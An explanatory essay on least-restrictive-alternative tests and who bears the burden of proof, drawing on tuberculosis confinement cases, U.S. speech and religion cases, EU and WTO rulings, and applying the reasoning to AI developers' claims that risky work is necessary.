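# Who must prove that no safer alternative exists: least-restrictive-alternative tests and AI developers' claims of necessity

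## What a least-restrictive-alternative test is, and what it means to bear the burden of proof

A least-restrictive-alternative test is a legal rule that justifies a measure only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. American courts also use the term "least restrictive means". Judges apply the rule mostly to governments that limit people's rights. The same reasoning applies to anyone who defends a harmful or dangerous action by saying that no safer alternative would work, as some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do.

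Suppose a man with infectious tuberculosis has missed several clinic appointments, and a city health officer asks a judge to confine him to a hospital. His lawyer replies that a nurse could visit him at home and watch him swallow each dose, which doctors call directly observed therapy. The judge must decide whether stopping the spread of a disease that can kill is important enough to justify limiting someone's liberty, whether confinement serves that aim, and whether a less restrictive measure, such as the nurse's visits, would serve it as well. In a tuberculosis case, the first two questions are usually easy. The third is harder because it requires predicting what the man would do if he went home.

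The New Jersey Superior Court decided such a case in *City of Newark v. J.S.* (1993). J.S. was a 40-year-old man with active tuberculosis and HIV who wanted to leave the hospital against medical advice. Earlier that year, a hospital had sent him by taxi to a shelter, with an appointment at a clinic a bus ride away. He had no money because his benefit check was going to a different hospital. He missed the appointment and was labeled "non-compliant". The state's 1912 tuberculosis statute let a judge commit anyone who was "an actual menace to the community" but gave no guidance on procedure or proof. Judge Goldman read modern requirements into it, so the city had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence and use the least restrictive means.

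Goldman accepted that a patient with a private bedroom might have isolated himself at home. But J.S. was homeless, a shelter was probably the worst place for him, and nobody had suggested anywhere less restrictive than a hospital. So the city won, but the confinement would end once three sputum tests came back negative, and the court would review it after three weeks with the burden again on the city. Goldman also refused to order J.S. to give samples or take his medication.

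### Where the test applies

In the United States, the test is part of strict scrutiny, the most demanding review in constitutional law, which requires a compelling interest and, in speech and religion cases, the least restrictive means. David Hudson's *Strict Scrutiny*, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, gives the example of *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a law on online pornography because filtering software would have restricted less speech. Another entry in the encyclopedia cites *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), in which the Court rejected an Arkansas ban on short beards in prison. In mental-health law, a federal appeals court had held by 1969 that judges must satisfy themselves that no less restrictive alternative to confinement exists, as the New Jersey Superior Court noted. Canadian and European judges apply the test as part of proportionality review. Under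 Canada's *Oakes* test, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the government must show an important aim, a rational connection between measure and aim, and "minimal impairment" of the right, after which the court weighs the measure's benefits against its harms. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had wrongly confined a man with HIV. According to a summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the government had offered no examples of less restrictive measures that it had considered and found insufficient. World Trade Organization panels apply a similar test to countries that restrict imports to protect health. Public-health ethicists also use the test outside court.

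Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, give an ethical version of the test and also discuss tuberculosis. They argue that, other things being equal, incentives for patients to finish their treatment take priority over forcible detention, and that whoever favors detention carries the "burden of moral proof". That burden is fairly light. The proponent needs a good-faith belief backed by supportable reasons, and in many contexts need not first show that gentler measures have been tried and failed. Delaware's tuberculosis statute, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, is much stricter. Officials must prove that they have exhausted all other reasonable means of getting voluntary compliance and that no less restrictive alternative exists. Both rules put the burden on the party that wants to confine the patient, yet they could give opposite results in the same case.

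### Production, persuasion and presumptions

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties, a history the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to put a point in issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party bearing it loses if doubt remains.

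Suppose the law puts both burdens on the health officer, who comes to court with only the diagnosis. The officer has produced no evidence that home treatment would fail, so the patient's lawyer need not call any witnesses on that point. Suppose instead that the officer brings the record of missed appointments and a doctor who expects more of them. Now the patient would be unwise to stay silent. Perhaps his sister testifies that he can have her spare room and that she will let the nurse in every morning. The need to answer with evidence can pass back and forth like this throughout the hearing, but the burden of persuasion stays where it started, as the highest court of Massachusetts had said by 1833.

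If the doctor and the sister are equally believable and the judge cannot tell whether treatment at home would work, the judge must still decide. The patient goes home if the officer bears the burden of persuasion. The same testimony would send him to the hospital if the law instead made him prove that home treatment would work.

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can change the result of a real case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, objected to a Maryland school district's education plan for him. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

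The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, under the ordinary rule that whoever asks for relief must prove the case. Justice O'Connor wrote in the opinion that the evidence will be evenly balanced in very few cases. That may be right about school plans, where teachers and outside experts can examine the child, but it is less reassuring about alternatives nobody has tried, since both sides may have little evidence. O'Connor thought the parents' best argument was that the district knew more than they did. Courts do sometimes excuse a litigant from proving facts that only the opponent knows, but Congress had already dealt with much of that problem by giving parents the right to see every record, get an independent evaluation, and learn which other options the school had considered and rejected.

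The ordinary rule does not hold in many constitutional cases. A person who sues over a censorship law is asking for relief, and she must first show that the law limits her speech. The government, as the party restricting her, must then justify the limit. The difference between these two roles is hard to see in the health officer's case, because the officer both asks the court to act and wants to restrict someone.

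A presumption can also change what each party must prove. It lets a court treat one fact as established once a party has proved another. One of the claimants in *Greenwich Collieries*, Andrew Ondecko, had mined coal for 31 years and sought benefits for black lung disease. A regulation presumed that a miner with the disease and at least ten years in the mines had developed it through the work, unless the other side could show otherwise. The judge relied on a different Labor Department rule to decide whether Ondecko had the disease and was totally disabled by it. Under that rule, the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this second rule because Congress had put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking an award.

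A legislature could also write a presumption for tuberculosis, for instance that a patient who has twice abandoned treatment will abandon it again. The patient would then have to bring evidence of a change. There are limits to what a legislature can presume. Canada's Narcotic Control Act presumed that anyone in possession of a drug meant to traffic in it. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada held that this provision violated the presumption of innocence and that the government could not justify the violation. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)* describes the decision, which gave the *Oakes* test its name.

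### How sure the judge must be

The burden of persuasion has more than one component, as the evidence scholar Dale Nance explains in *The Burdens of Proof*. One is which party bears it. Another is its weight, or how sure the decision-maker must be before that party has met it, which lawyers call the standard of proof. American law has three usual standards. A preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal convictions. Clear and convincing evidence lies somewhere between the two.

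Preponderance remains the default in civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that courts should depart from it only where a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases that usually involve unusual government coercion of an individual. A private food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the overtime law. The workers argued for a higher standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence, but the Court rejected their argument.

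The leading example of a heightened standard is *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that a standard of proof distributes the risk of error between the parties. A preponderance standard splits that risk roughly equally, and a person who could lose his liberty indefinitely should not have to bear an equal share of it. But Burger also thought psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and future danger beyond a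 reasonable doubt, and people who badly needed treatment would then go without it.

Simple arithmetic can illustrate the logic of the standards, although courts do not attach official numbers to them. Suppose that wrongly confining a patient is *k* times as bad as wrongly releasing one. A judge who wants to minimize expected harm should then confine only if the probability that confinement is needed exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If wrongful confinement is three times as bad, the threshold is three quarters, and a judge who is 65 percent sure that the man would stop taking his pills should let him go. Under the higher threshold, the officer loses not only ties but also some cases in which the evidence favors confinement, so O'Connor's remark about the rarity of equipoise does not settle how much the burden matters. If wrongful release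 is the worse error, *k* is less than one and the case for a demanding standard is weaker.

Burger admitted that nobody knew how much the wording of a standard affects real jurors, and he found no study that compared all three standards. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the decision, criticizes the choice of the middle standard. It argues that commitment should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the unreliability of psychiatric opinion is a problem for experts and legislatures. The objection has some force, since the difficulty of proving danger is an odd reason to make confinement easier. Burger's answer was that a wrongful release also harms the patient, and that doctors and relatives have continuing chances to correct a wrongful commitment.

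The least-restrictive-alternative test does not set its own standard of proof. Canadian governments need only meet the balance of probabilities, which is the same as the preponderance standard, although the Department of Justice Canada adds that they generally need cogent and persuasive evidence. For isolating tuberculosis patients in the United States, the public-health agency CDC describes clear and convincing evidence as the general requirement. Officials can meet that standard even when they must prove what a patient is likely to do in the future. In a California case that Justia publishes, a detained patient testified that he would keep taking his pills if released, because he now understood that he would fall ill again without them. The trial judge looked at his recent conduct, found clear and convincing evidence that he could not be relied on, and renewed the detention for 90 days.

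### The same doubt about AI

A developer of advanced AI makes a necessity claim when it argues that its work, though dangerous, is needed to reduce some risk, for example because others will build the technology anyway and do it less carefully. This claim means that no safer path would do. A safer path is one that pursues the same reduction of risk while adding less risk than the developer's plan. Much of the evidence will concern things that nobody has tried, so some doubt will remain, and someone must bear it. Under the ordinary rule for lawsuits, a person who wanted a court to stop the developer would have to prove that a safer path exists, whereas under the rule for the health officer, the developer would have to prove that none does. It is not obvious which rule fits, because the officer wants to restrict one known patient, while the developer exposes a great many people to a risk and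 would itself be the restricted party if a government stepped in.

Some proposals would place a safety burden on AI developers, which is a duty to show that a system is safe enough. A necessity burden is a duty to show that no safer alternative would achieve the same aim. A developer could meet either burden and fail the other.

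## How strict scrutiny makes the government disprove alternatives

The health officer in a tuberculosis case has to rule out gentler measures for one patient, while a government that restricts speech has to justify a rule for everybody. Under strict scrutiny, it must show that the gentler measures its critics propose would be less effective. The clearest example is the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), a case about online pornography in which the gentler alternative was filtering software.

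### The law and the software

Congress first tried to keep online pornography away from children with the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Court ruled against that law a year later in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, partly because less restrictive alternatives existed. Congress then wrote a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998. Anyone who knowingly posted material "harmful to minors" on the Web for commercial purposes faced a fine of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. The definition adapted the test for obscenity to people under 17, so it covered some material that adults have a constitutional right to see. Publishers could escape conviction by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for example by requiring a credit card, but this was an affirmative defense, which the accused must raise and prove.

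A group of web publishers and free-speech advocates sued before prosecutors had brought any cases. They asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until trial, arguing that filtering software would protect children while restricting much less speech. The judge granted the injunction in February 1999. The appeals lasted more than five years and reached the Supreme Court twice, first on a different question. The second time, the Court upheld the injunction by five votes to four.

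### What the government had to prove

People who ask for a preliminary injunction normally have to show that they will probably win at trial. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that their chance of winning depends on who bears the burden of proof at trial. Courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid, so the government bears that burden. The challengers therefore counted as likely to win unless the government showed that their proposed alternatives would be less effective than COPA.

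Kennedy explained briefly why filters are less restrictive than COPA. COPA limited speech at its source, for every visitor. A filter works at the receiving end, so adults without children don't have to install one and parents can switch theirs off. With filters, nobody would have to give a credit card number, and no publisher would risk prison.

Effectiveness was the harder comparison. COPA did not stop children from reaching foreign websites, and one witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad. American publishers could move overseas to escape the law, and minors with their own credit cards could get past age checks. Filters could block foreign pages and cover email as well as the Web. Kennedy also relied on an October 2000 report by a commission that Congress had created in COPA to compare ways of protecting children. The commission scored server-based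 filters 7.4 for effectiveness and filters on the user's own computer 6.5, compared with 5.9 for independent checks of adult ID and 5.5 for credit card checks.

A body Congress had set up favored the challengers' alternative, which was awkward for the government. But the scores are fairly weak evidence. They rank the methods without showing how much pornography would get past a filter, and only 0.6 of a point separates the weaker kind of filter from the stronger kind of age check. The record contained no better data. The district judge had noted in 1999 that neither side presented evidence on how often filters missed pornography or blocked innocent pages.

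That gap counted only against the government. Everyone agreed that filters made both kinds of mistake, but Kennedy held that pointing out flaws in an alternative was not enough. COPA had flaws too, and the government had to show that filters worked less well than COPA. The challengers did not have to prove, or even offer to prove, that filters worked better.

Kennedy gave little weight to the argument that filters were not an available alternative because Congress could not make people use them. He reasoned that Congress could give schools and libraries strong incentives to install filters, and could encourage companies to improve them and parents to use them. He noted that Congress had passed COPA because it thought the internet was frustrating parents' efforts to supervise their children. If parents lacked the ability to control what their children saw, a program promoting filters could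 give them that ability.

### An alternative that almost nobody used

Kennedy's closest precedent was *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), for which he had also written the majority opinion. Cable companies scrambled sexual channels for households that did not subscribe to them, but some picture or sound sometimes came through. Congress required the companies either to block the channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when children were unlikely to be watching. Most companies chose the late hours, although 30 to 50 percent of the viewing of adult programming took place outside those hours.

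Playboy proposed relying on another part of the same statute, which let any household have a channel blocked for free on request. Blocking on request had already been the only protection for more than a year, while a court order suspended the restriction on hours. In that time, fewer than 0.5 percent of cable subscribers asked for it.

The government treated the low uptake as proof that the alternative had failed, since an option that so few people use cannot be protecting many children. But parents might not have heard of the option, which the companies had done little to publicize, or they might not have thought the stray images were much of a problem. The government had not shown which explanation was right, and Kennedy wrote that "the tie goes to free expression". He added that courts should not presume that fully informed parents will fail to act.

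The rule is demanding. In the tuberculosis cases, a record of missed appointments counted heavily against letting the patient go home, but here a record of disuse counted for little because it did not show how well the same alternative would work if it were better publicized. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a government can lose because of a version of an alternative that nobody has tried.

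### Breyer's dissent and the choice of baseline

Justice Breyer dissented in both cases. In *Ashcroft*, he agreed with the majority that strict scrutiny applied and that the government had to show that COPA was the least restrictive means. He thought it had done so. (Justice Scalia, who dissented separately, thought that commercial pornography did not deserve strict scrutiny at all.)

Breyer first considered how much COPA would burden speech, which he said the majority had not properly examined. On his reading, the law covered very little beyond legally obscene material and did not threaten novels or sex education. An adult would pay less than $20 a year for an age-verification service, and some might fear embarrassment. The pornographers' trade association said such checks were already standard practice.

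Breyer was much more critical of filters. He argued that they relied on words, so they could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo if the page had no text. They cost a family about $40, and they did not help children whose parents were at work or who spent the afternoon at a friend's house without a filter. They also blocked a lot of innocent material. On this point he quoted the American Civil Liberties Union, which proposed filters in court as the less restrictive alternative but had earlier told Congress that they blocked information about the Quakers and the AIDS Quilt and did not effectively block the sites they were supposed to block.

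Breyer's deeper objection concerned the baseline against which a court measures the law. Filters were already on sale when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography, so he treated filters as part of the status quo. He argued that the status quo is always less restrictive than a new law, so it makes no sense to count it as an alternative. In his view, the court should compare a world with filters to a world with filters and age checks. Even if every foreign site ignored COPA, the law would still affect the 60 percent of the material that was domestic.

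Kennedy rejected that starting point. A court that asks only whether a law adds something to what already exists, he wrote, could justify any restriction on speech. The court should instead ask whether the law is the least restrictive of the effective measures available. He also did not accept that filters were merely part of the status quo, because Congress could do much more to promote them.

Some invented figures make the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of pornographic pages, half of homes already have one, and a government campaign would raise that share to 70 percent. Suppose also that age checks work perfectly on American sites, which carry 60 percent of the pages, and have no effect on the rest.

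| Policy | Share of pages blocked, averaged over all homes |
|---|---|
| Existing filters only | 45% |
| Age checks only | 60% |
| Campaign to promote filters | 63% |
| Existing filters plus age checks | 78% |

Kennedy asked whether COPA would keep more material from children than the alternative would. On these figures it would not, since age checks block 60 percent and promoted filters block 63 percent, so the government loses. Breyer compared 45 percent with 78 percent, which makes the law look very useful. Kennedy did not really answer Breyer's point that COPA would not have removed anyone's filter, so the practical choice for Congress was between 78 percent and 63 percent. But almost any extra restriction, however harsh, would raise the total in the same way. Breyer replied that a court would still weigh burdens and alternatives before reaching a final answer. That is true, but his approach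 means the least-restrictive-alternative test constrains the government less, because a new restriction added to everything that already exists will usually be more effective than a gentler measure.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for a developer's necessity claim. A company that builds advanced AI to study its dangers can probably show that its research adds to what is already known, but showing that a safer path would have achieved less is much harder.

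Breyer also complained that no government can disprove every solution a judge might imagine. He pointed out that Congress had spent eight years on the problem, passed two statutes and been through three Supreme Court cases, and he asked what law would pass the test if COPA did not.

### A new record and a second loss

Kennedy left open whether COPA could survive strict scrutiny. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a full trial, where the government could still try to prove that filters were less effective than the law.

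One reason was the age of the evidence, since the district judge had made his findings in February 1999. The number of internet hosts, a rough measure of the network's size, had grown from 36.7 million in July 1998 to 233.1 million in January 2004, and filters had probably improved. Congress had also passed two more laws that might count as less restrictive alternatives. One banned misleading domain names, and the other created a section of the internet for material suitable for children under 13. Kennedy wrote that some delay between findings and a final appeal is unavoidable, but this case had been through the appeals court twice. Later changes can favor either of the technologies being compared, so a government that fails to meet its burden one year might meet it later.

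Kennedy also compared the harm that each possible mistake would do, much as Chief Justice Burger had done when choosing a standard of proof for commitment to a mental hospital. Wrongly keeping the injunction would do little harm, because no prosecutions were under way and the government could still enforce the ordinary obscenity laws. But publishers might censor themselves to avoid the risk of a criminal trial if the Court lifted the injunction by mistake.

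The new trial produced information that had been missing in 1999, because experts ran filters against samples of web pages and counted the errors. Breyer had doubted that a new trial would achieve anything, since neither side had offered more evidence and he did not understand what it might consist of. In March 2007, Judge Lowell Reed, who had granted the original injunction, found that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. He concluded that even the government's own study showed all but the worst filters doing far better than COPA would, and he blocked the law permanently. The federal appeals court agreed in 2008, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, so COPA never took effect.

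The 95 percent figure applies only to filters that someone has switched on, so it does not resolve Breyer's worry about parents who never install one. A different rule about parental cooperation might have produced a different result. But the trial turned an argument about two untested policies into one about measured error rates, and by then both sides had good reason to measure them.

### The same alternative under intermediate scrutiny

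In 2023, Texas passed a law with the same aim. It requires commercial websites to verify that each visitor is at least 18 if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or records such as those of a job or mortgage. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the material. By 2025, at least 21 other states had similar laws. Pornography industry representatives sued and again proposed filtering software as an alternative, along with a rule that internet providers block adult sites unless a household asks for them. The district judge applied strict scrutiny and suspended the law. An appeals court applied rational-basis review, which requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and let the law stand.

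In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices voted to uphold Texas's age-verification law under intermediate scrutiny, a test between rational-basis review and strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not require the least restrictive means. Justice Thomas wrote that the law would survive even if filters and blocking by internet providers were equally effective or better. Under strict scrutiny, Texas would have lost on that assumption.

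The difference comes partly from the baseline. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state can succeed by showing that its aim "would be achieved less effectively" without the law, as long as the burden on speech is not excessive. This is close to the comparison Breyer wanted in 2004. Using the invented figures above, Texas would point to the rise from 45 percent to 78 percent and would not have to discuss the campaign to promote filters.

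Thomas had voted against COPA in 2004, so he needed to explain why Texas should face an easier test. He argued that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age. Adults have a right to see much of the material, but in his view not without an age check, so any burden on them is incidental. He treated COPA as a ban because a publisher who had checked every visitor's age could still be prosecuted and would then have to prove the checks as a defense. In Texas, the state must prove that the website failed to check. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, called that difference "but a smidge", because it would matter only when a jury found the evidence on age checks evenly balanced. Justice O'Connor had said much the same about burdens of persuasion generally.

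Thomas also stressed how much technology had changed since 1999, when two in five American households had internet access at home and most connected by dial-up. In 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. Kagan accepted that technology had changed. She thought the change might help Texas prove that filters no longer worked as well as age checks, but did not excuse Texas from having to prove it.

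### Whether any law can pass

Much of the disagreement was about how hard strict scrutiny is to survive. Thomas wrote that it works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". The test exists to stop governments from restricting speech because they dislike its content. He thought that if ordinary laws could pass it whenever their aims were good enough, it would stop protecting speech that deserves full protection. By his count, the Supreme Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it. That 2010 case concerned support for foreign terrorist groups, and the Court had deferred to the executive branch on national security. *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (Winkler, 2006) found a survival rate of about 30 percent across federal courts and all areas of law.

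Given this view of the test, Thomas argued that if strict scrutiny applied to websites, it would also apply to the age checks that most states require of shops selling sexual material. Courts would then have to strike down rules that nobody had seriously challenged in almost sixty years, or weaken the test to save them. The challengers said that checks in shops would almost surely pass, but Thomas was less confident. He cited *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors despite doubting that science had established the harm. A court applying strict scrutiny could not have set that doubt aside so easily.

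Kagan answered that strict scrutiny is rigorous but that a law can survive it. Everyone agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest, and Texas might well be right that filters could not match age checks. If so, the court would set filters aside and ask only whether some equally effective way of checking ages burdened adults less. The method could matter a good deal, because adults worry that a website might sell or leak a record of what they watch. The law would survive if Texas had no better option, but if it had one, Kagan saw no reason to excuse the state from using it. She accused the majority of deciding that the law should stand and then choosing a test the law would pass.

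Kagan has the better account of what a test about alternatives is for. If nearly every law fails whatever the evidence, there is little point in comparing filters with age checks. Thomas's history is still hard to dismiss, since very few speech restrictions have met the burden at the Supreme Court. The drawback of his solution is that Texas no longer has to compare its law with filters at all, so the kind of evidence that took years to assemble in the COPA case becomes unnecessary. The Cato Institute criticized the Court for applying a weaker test to burdens on speech than to bans, a distinction that *Playboy* had rejected. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court used a less stringent test than in 2004, even though both laws burdened adults' speech.

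### Talk therapy in Colorado

The Supreme Court soon extended strict scrutiny to another law meant to protect children. *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, concerned a Colorado ban on "conversion therapy" for minors by licensed counselors, which covers attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, said the ban violated her freedom of speech. The lower courts had applied rational-basis review because they treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

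Eight justices disagreed. Colorado allowed Chiles to support a client who was exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition, but not to help one who wanted to reduce same-sex attraction. The law therefore favored one viewpoint over another, which the Court considers worse than restricting a whole subject. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought Colorado was regulating medical care. Stohr, in *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, quotes her remark that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's article *Chiles v. Salazar* describes the case as the first use of the First Amendment to apply strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy.

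The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, but SCOTUSblog reported that they strongly hinted the ban would fail. Colorado must now prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. One possible alternative is malpractice law, which the Supreme Court said leaves more room for speech because a client must prove that the counselor's breach of duty caused an injury. If Chiles proposes it, Colorado will need evidence that malpractice suits brought after the harm would protect minors less well than a ban.

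## Who has to name the alternatives

Colorado can gather evidence about malpractice law because the Supreme Court has already mentioned it, but not about every measure that a lawyer or judge might think of later. The claim that no gentler measure would work covers an open-ended set of measures, so showing that many alternatives fail can't quite prove it, though one good counterexample is enough to disprove it.

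Some negatives are much easier to prove. Prosecutors who charge someone with re-entering the United States without permission must prove that the person had none, but they can search the records where permission would appear. No such record exists for all possible policies, and two measures that fail separately might work together, or a measure that fails on a small budget might succeed on a larger one. An AI developer that claims no safer path exists has the same problem. Someone has to say which alternatives are worth discussing before anyone can prove that they would fail, and legal systems disagree about who that should be.

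### The eagle feathers

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed the problem at length in *United States v. Wilgus* (2011), a case about eagle feathers. In June 1998, the Utah Highway Patrol stopped a truck and found 137 eagle feathers belonging to a passenger, Samuel Wilgus. Wilgus grew up a Baptist but later lived with members of the Southern Paiute Nation and took up a Native American religion. Native Americans had given him the feathers, at least one of them for religious reasons.

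The Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act bans possession of eagle feathers except for the religious purposes of Indian tribes. The government gives permits only to members of federally recognized tribes, and Paiute law does not let the tribe adopt outsiders. Wilgus pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors but kept his right to appeal. He based his defense on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which applies strict scrutiny when the federal government substantially burdens someone's religious practice.

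The first appeal, *United States v. Hardman* (2002), combined his case with two similar ones. The Tenth Circuit accepted that the government had two compelling interests, protecting eagles and preserving Native American culture, but found too little evidence about the alternatives. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, it sent two of the cases back for fact-finding and ruled against the government in the third because the government had not supported its claims about opening up the permit system. The judges wanted to know how the eagle population was changing, whether its recovery had made more feathers available, and how many people outside the tribes would apply for permits. On the last point, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah later recalled, they asked for "hard evidence that there are substantial numbers".

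The government could show that feathers were scarce. A federal repository in Colorado collects dead eagles and distributes them to tribal members. In 2004 it received 1,647 eagles and 1,822 requests, and people waited three and a half years or more for a whole adult golden eagle. The number of new applicants was much harder to establish. A sociologist used census data and a national survey to estimate that about a third of those who followed Native American religions were not of Native American descent. Neither source was designed to measure this, and another government witness said nobody had studied the question reliably. The Utah court discounted the estimate and ruled in 2009 that the government could let all sincere practitioners apply for permits, though it admitted that this would be an experiment with some unforeseen risks.

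The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Ebel observed that, on its face, the least-restrictive-alternative test makes the government prove that nobody could ever think of a better rule. He adopted a lighter burden, under which the government must use evidence in the record to support its own choice and to refute the alternatives that the challenger offers. Judges should keep to the alternatives that the parties have put forward, because the test is "not an open-ended invitation to the judicial imagination".

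Ebel relaxed this rule almost immediately. Wilgus had proposed letting tribal members give feathers to outsiders who shared their religion, but the idea of opening the permit system came from the trial judge. A strict reading of the rule would have excluded the judge's idea. Ebel considered it anyway, partly because Wilgus's own arguments were so unfocused.

He rejected both ideas. Both would leave fewer feathers for the tribes, though neither seemed likely to endanger eagles, since the law forbids any permit that would threaten their preservation. More applicants would mean a longer wait at the repository, and wildlife agents would have to decide whether a suspect's religious beliefs were sincere. If tribal members could give feathers away, black-market dealers could pose as sincere practitioners. The government cannot mark lawful feathers, because that would destroy their religious value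 for many Native Americans.

Ebel's definition of the government's interest largely decided the result. He held that the interest was in protecting the culture of federally recognized tribes, not Native American religion in general. The supply of feathers was more or less fixed, so any feather that lawfully reached Wilgus was one fewer for the tribes, and only an alternative that increased the supply could have passed. Wilgus suggested two in his brief. One was to tell the public more about the repository, which the government had already done without a net gain in feathers. The other was an amnesty for people who held feathers illegally. Ebel called the amnesty perhaps a laudable idea but dismissed it because nothing in the record showed that it would work.

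Missing evidence about a better-publicized blocking option counted against the government in *Playboy*, but in *Wilgus* missing evidence about an amnesty counted against the man who proposed it. A challenger in Wilgus's position therefore needs at least some evidence for the alternative he names, which amounts to a small burden of production. Ebel was also easier on the government than the judges of 2002, who had asked for hard evidence of substantial numbers. He inferred from the record that a "non-trivial number" of people would apply. The inference is reasonable, since Wilgus and his co-defendants would themselves have applied, but it gives little indication of how much longer the tribes would wait.

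The U.S. Supreme Court has since shifted some of the burden of naming alternatives back to the government. In *Ramirez v. Collier* (2022), a Texas death row prisoner wanted his pastor to touch him and pray aloud during his execution. A federal statute applies the same test to prisons, and Texas argued that the prisoner had to identify a less restrictive policy. *Keeping the Faith* (Reaves, 2024) reports that the Court replied that this "gets things backward". The Federalist Society's *Ramirez v. Collier* interprets the decision as requiring the state to rebut "obvious alternatives" even if the prisoner has not raised them. In Wilgus's case, opening the permit system would probably count as obvious because it removes the restriction he objected to, but an amnesty for feather owners might not.

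### Simple rules for Italian motorcycles

In European Union law, a country that restricts imports from other member states must show that the restriction is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Italy banned motorcycles from towing trailers, which left Italians with almost no reason to buy trailers made for motorcycles to tow. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sued. Italy's position looked weak because it had promised in 2003 to change the rule, offered no justification until the case reached court, and let motorcycles registered in other member states tow trailers on Italian roads.

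In *Commission v Italy* (2009), the European Court of Justice upheld Italy's ban on motorcycles towing trailers. Italy argued that an unapproved trailer could make a motorcycle unstable and harder to stop, and the Commission did not dispute the danger. The judges held that Italy had to show that its ban was appropriate and necessary, but did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well. Although they accepted that other measures could make towing reasonably safe, they thought a country should be free to choose a general and simple rule that drivers understand and the authorities can easily enforce.

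This standard is easier for governments to meet than the one in *Wilgus*. The judges knew of specific alternatives, which their Advocate General had listed, but they did not make Italy produce evidence against each one. They accepted the ease of administering a total ban as sufficient justification. An American judge might have paid more attention to the exception for foreign motorcycles, since the Utah court in the feather case noted that exceptions to a rule can be evidence that a less restrictive rule would work. Italy might at least have had to explain why foreign riders could tow trailers safely enough but Italian riders could not.

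### Alternatives in trade disputes

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) law, the objector must name the alternatives. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with an online gambling industry, complained about three American statutes that ban remote gambling services. The United States said the statutes were necessary to protect public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling. A panel rejected this defense because the United States had refused to hold talks with Antigua and so had not explored every alternative. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding.

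Under the Appellate Body's approach, the country defending a measure must first show that the measure appears necessary, given the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, and how much it restricts trade. The country need not list every alternative and rule each one out, which the Appellate Body called an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden". If the complaining country then proposes an alternative, the defending country must show that it is not "reasonably available". An alternative fails if the defending country cannot adopt it, would face prohibitive costs, or would not get the level of protection it has chosen.

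The only serious alternative Antigua proposed was negotiation. The Appellate Body held that negotiation did not count, because its result is uncertain and so can't be compared with an existing law. Antigua also complained that it had not had a proper chance to answer the American defense and that the panel should have looked for other alternatives. The Appellate Body replied that the panel did not have to consider alternatives Antigua had failed to identify. The United States therefore won on necessity.

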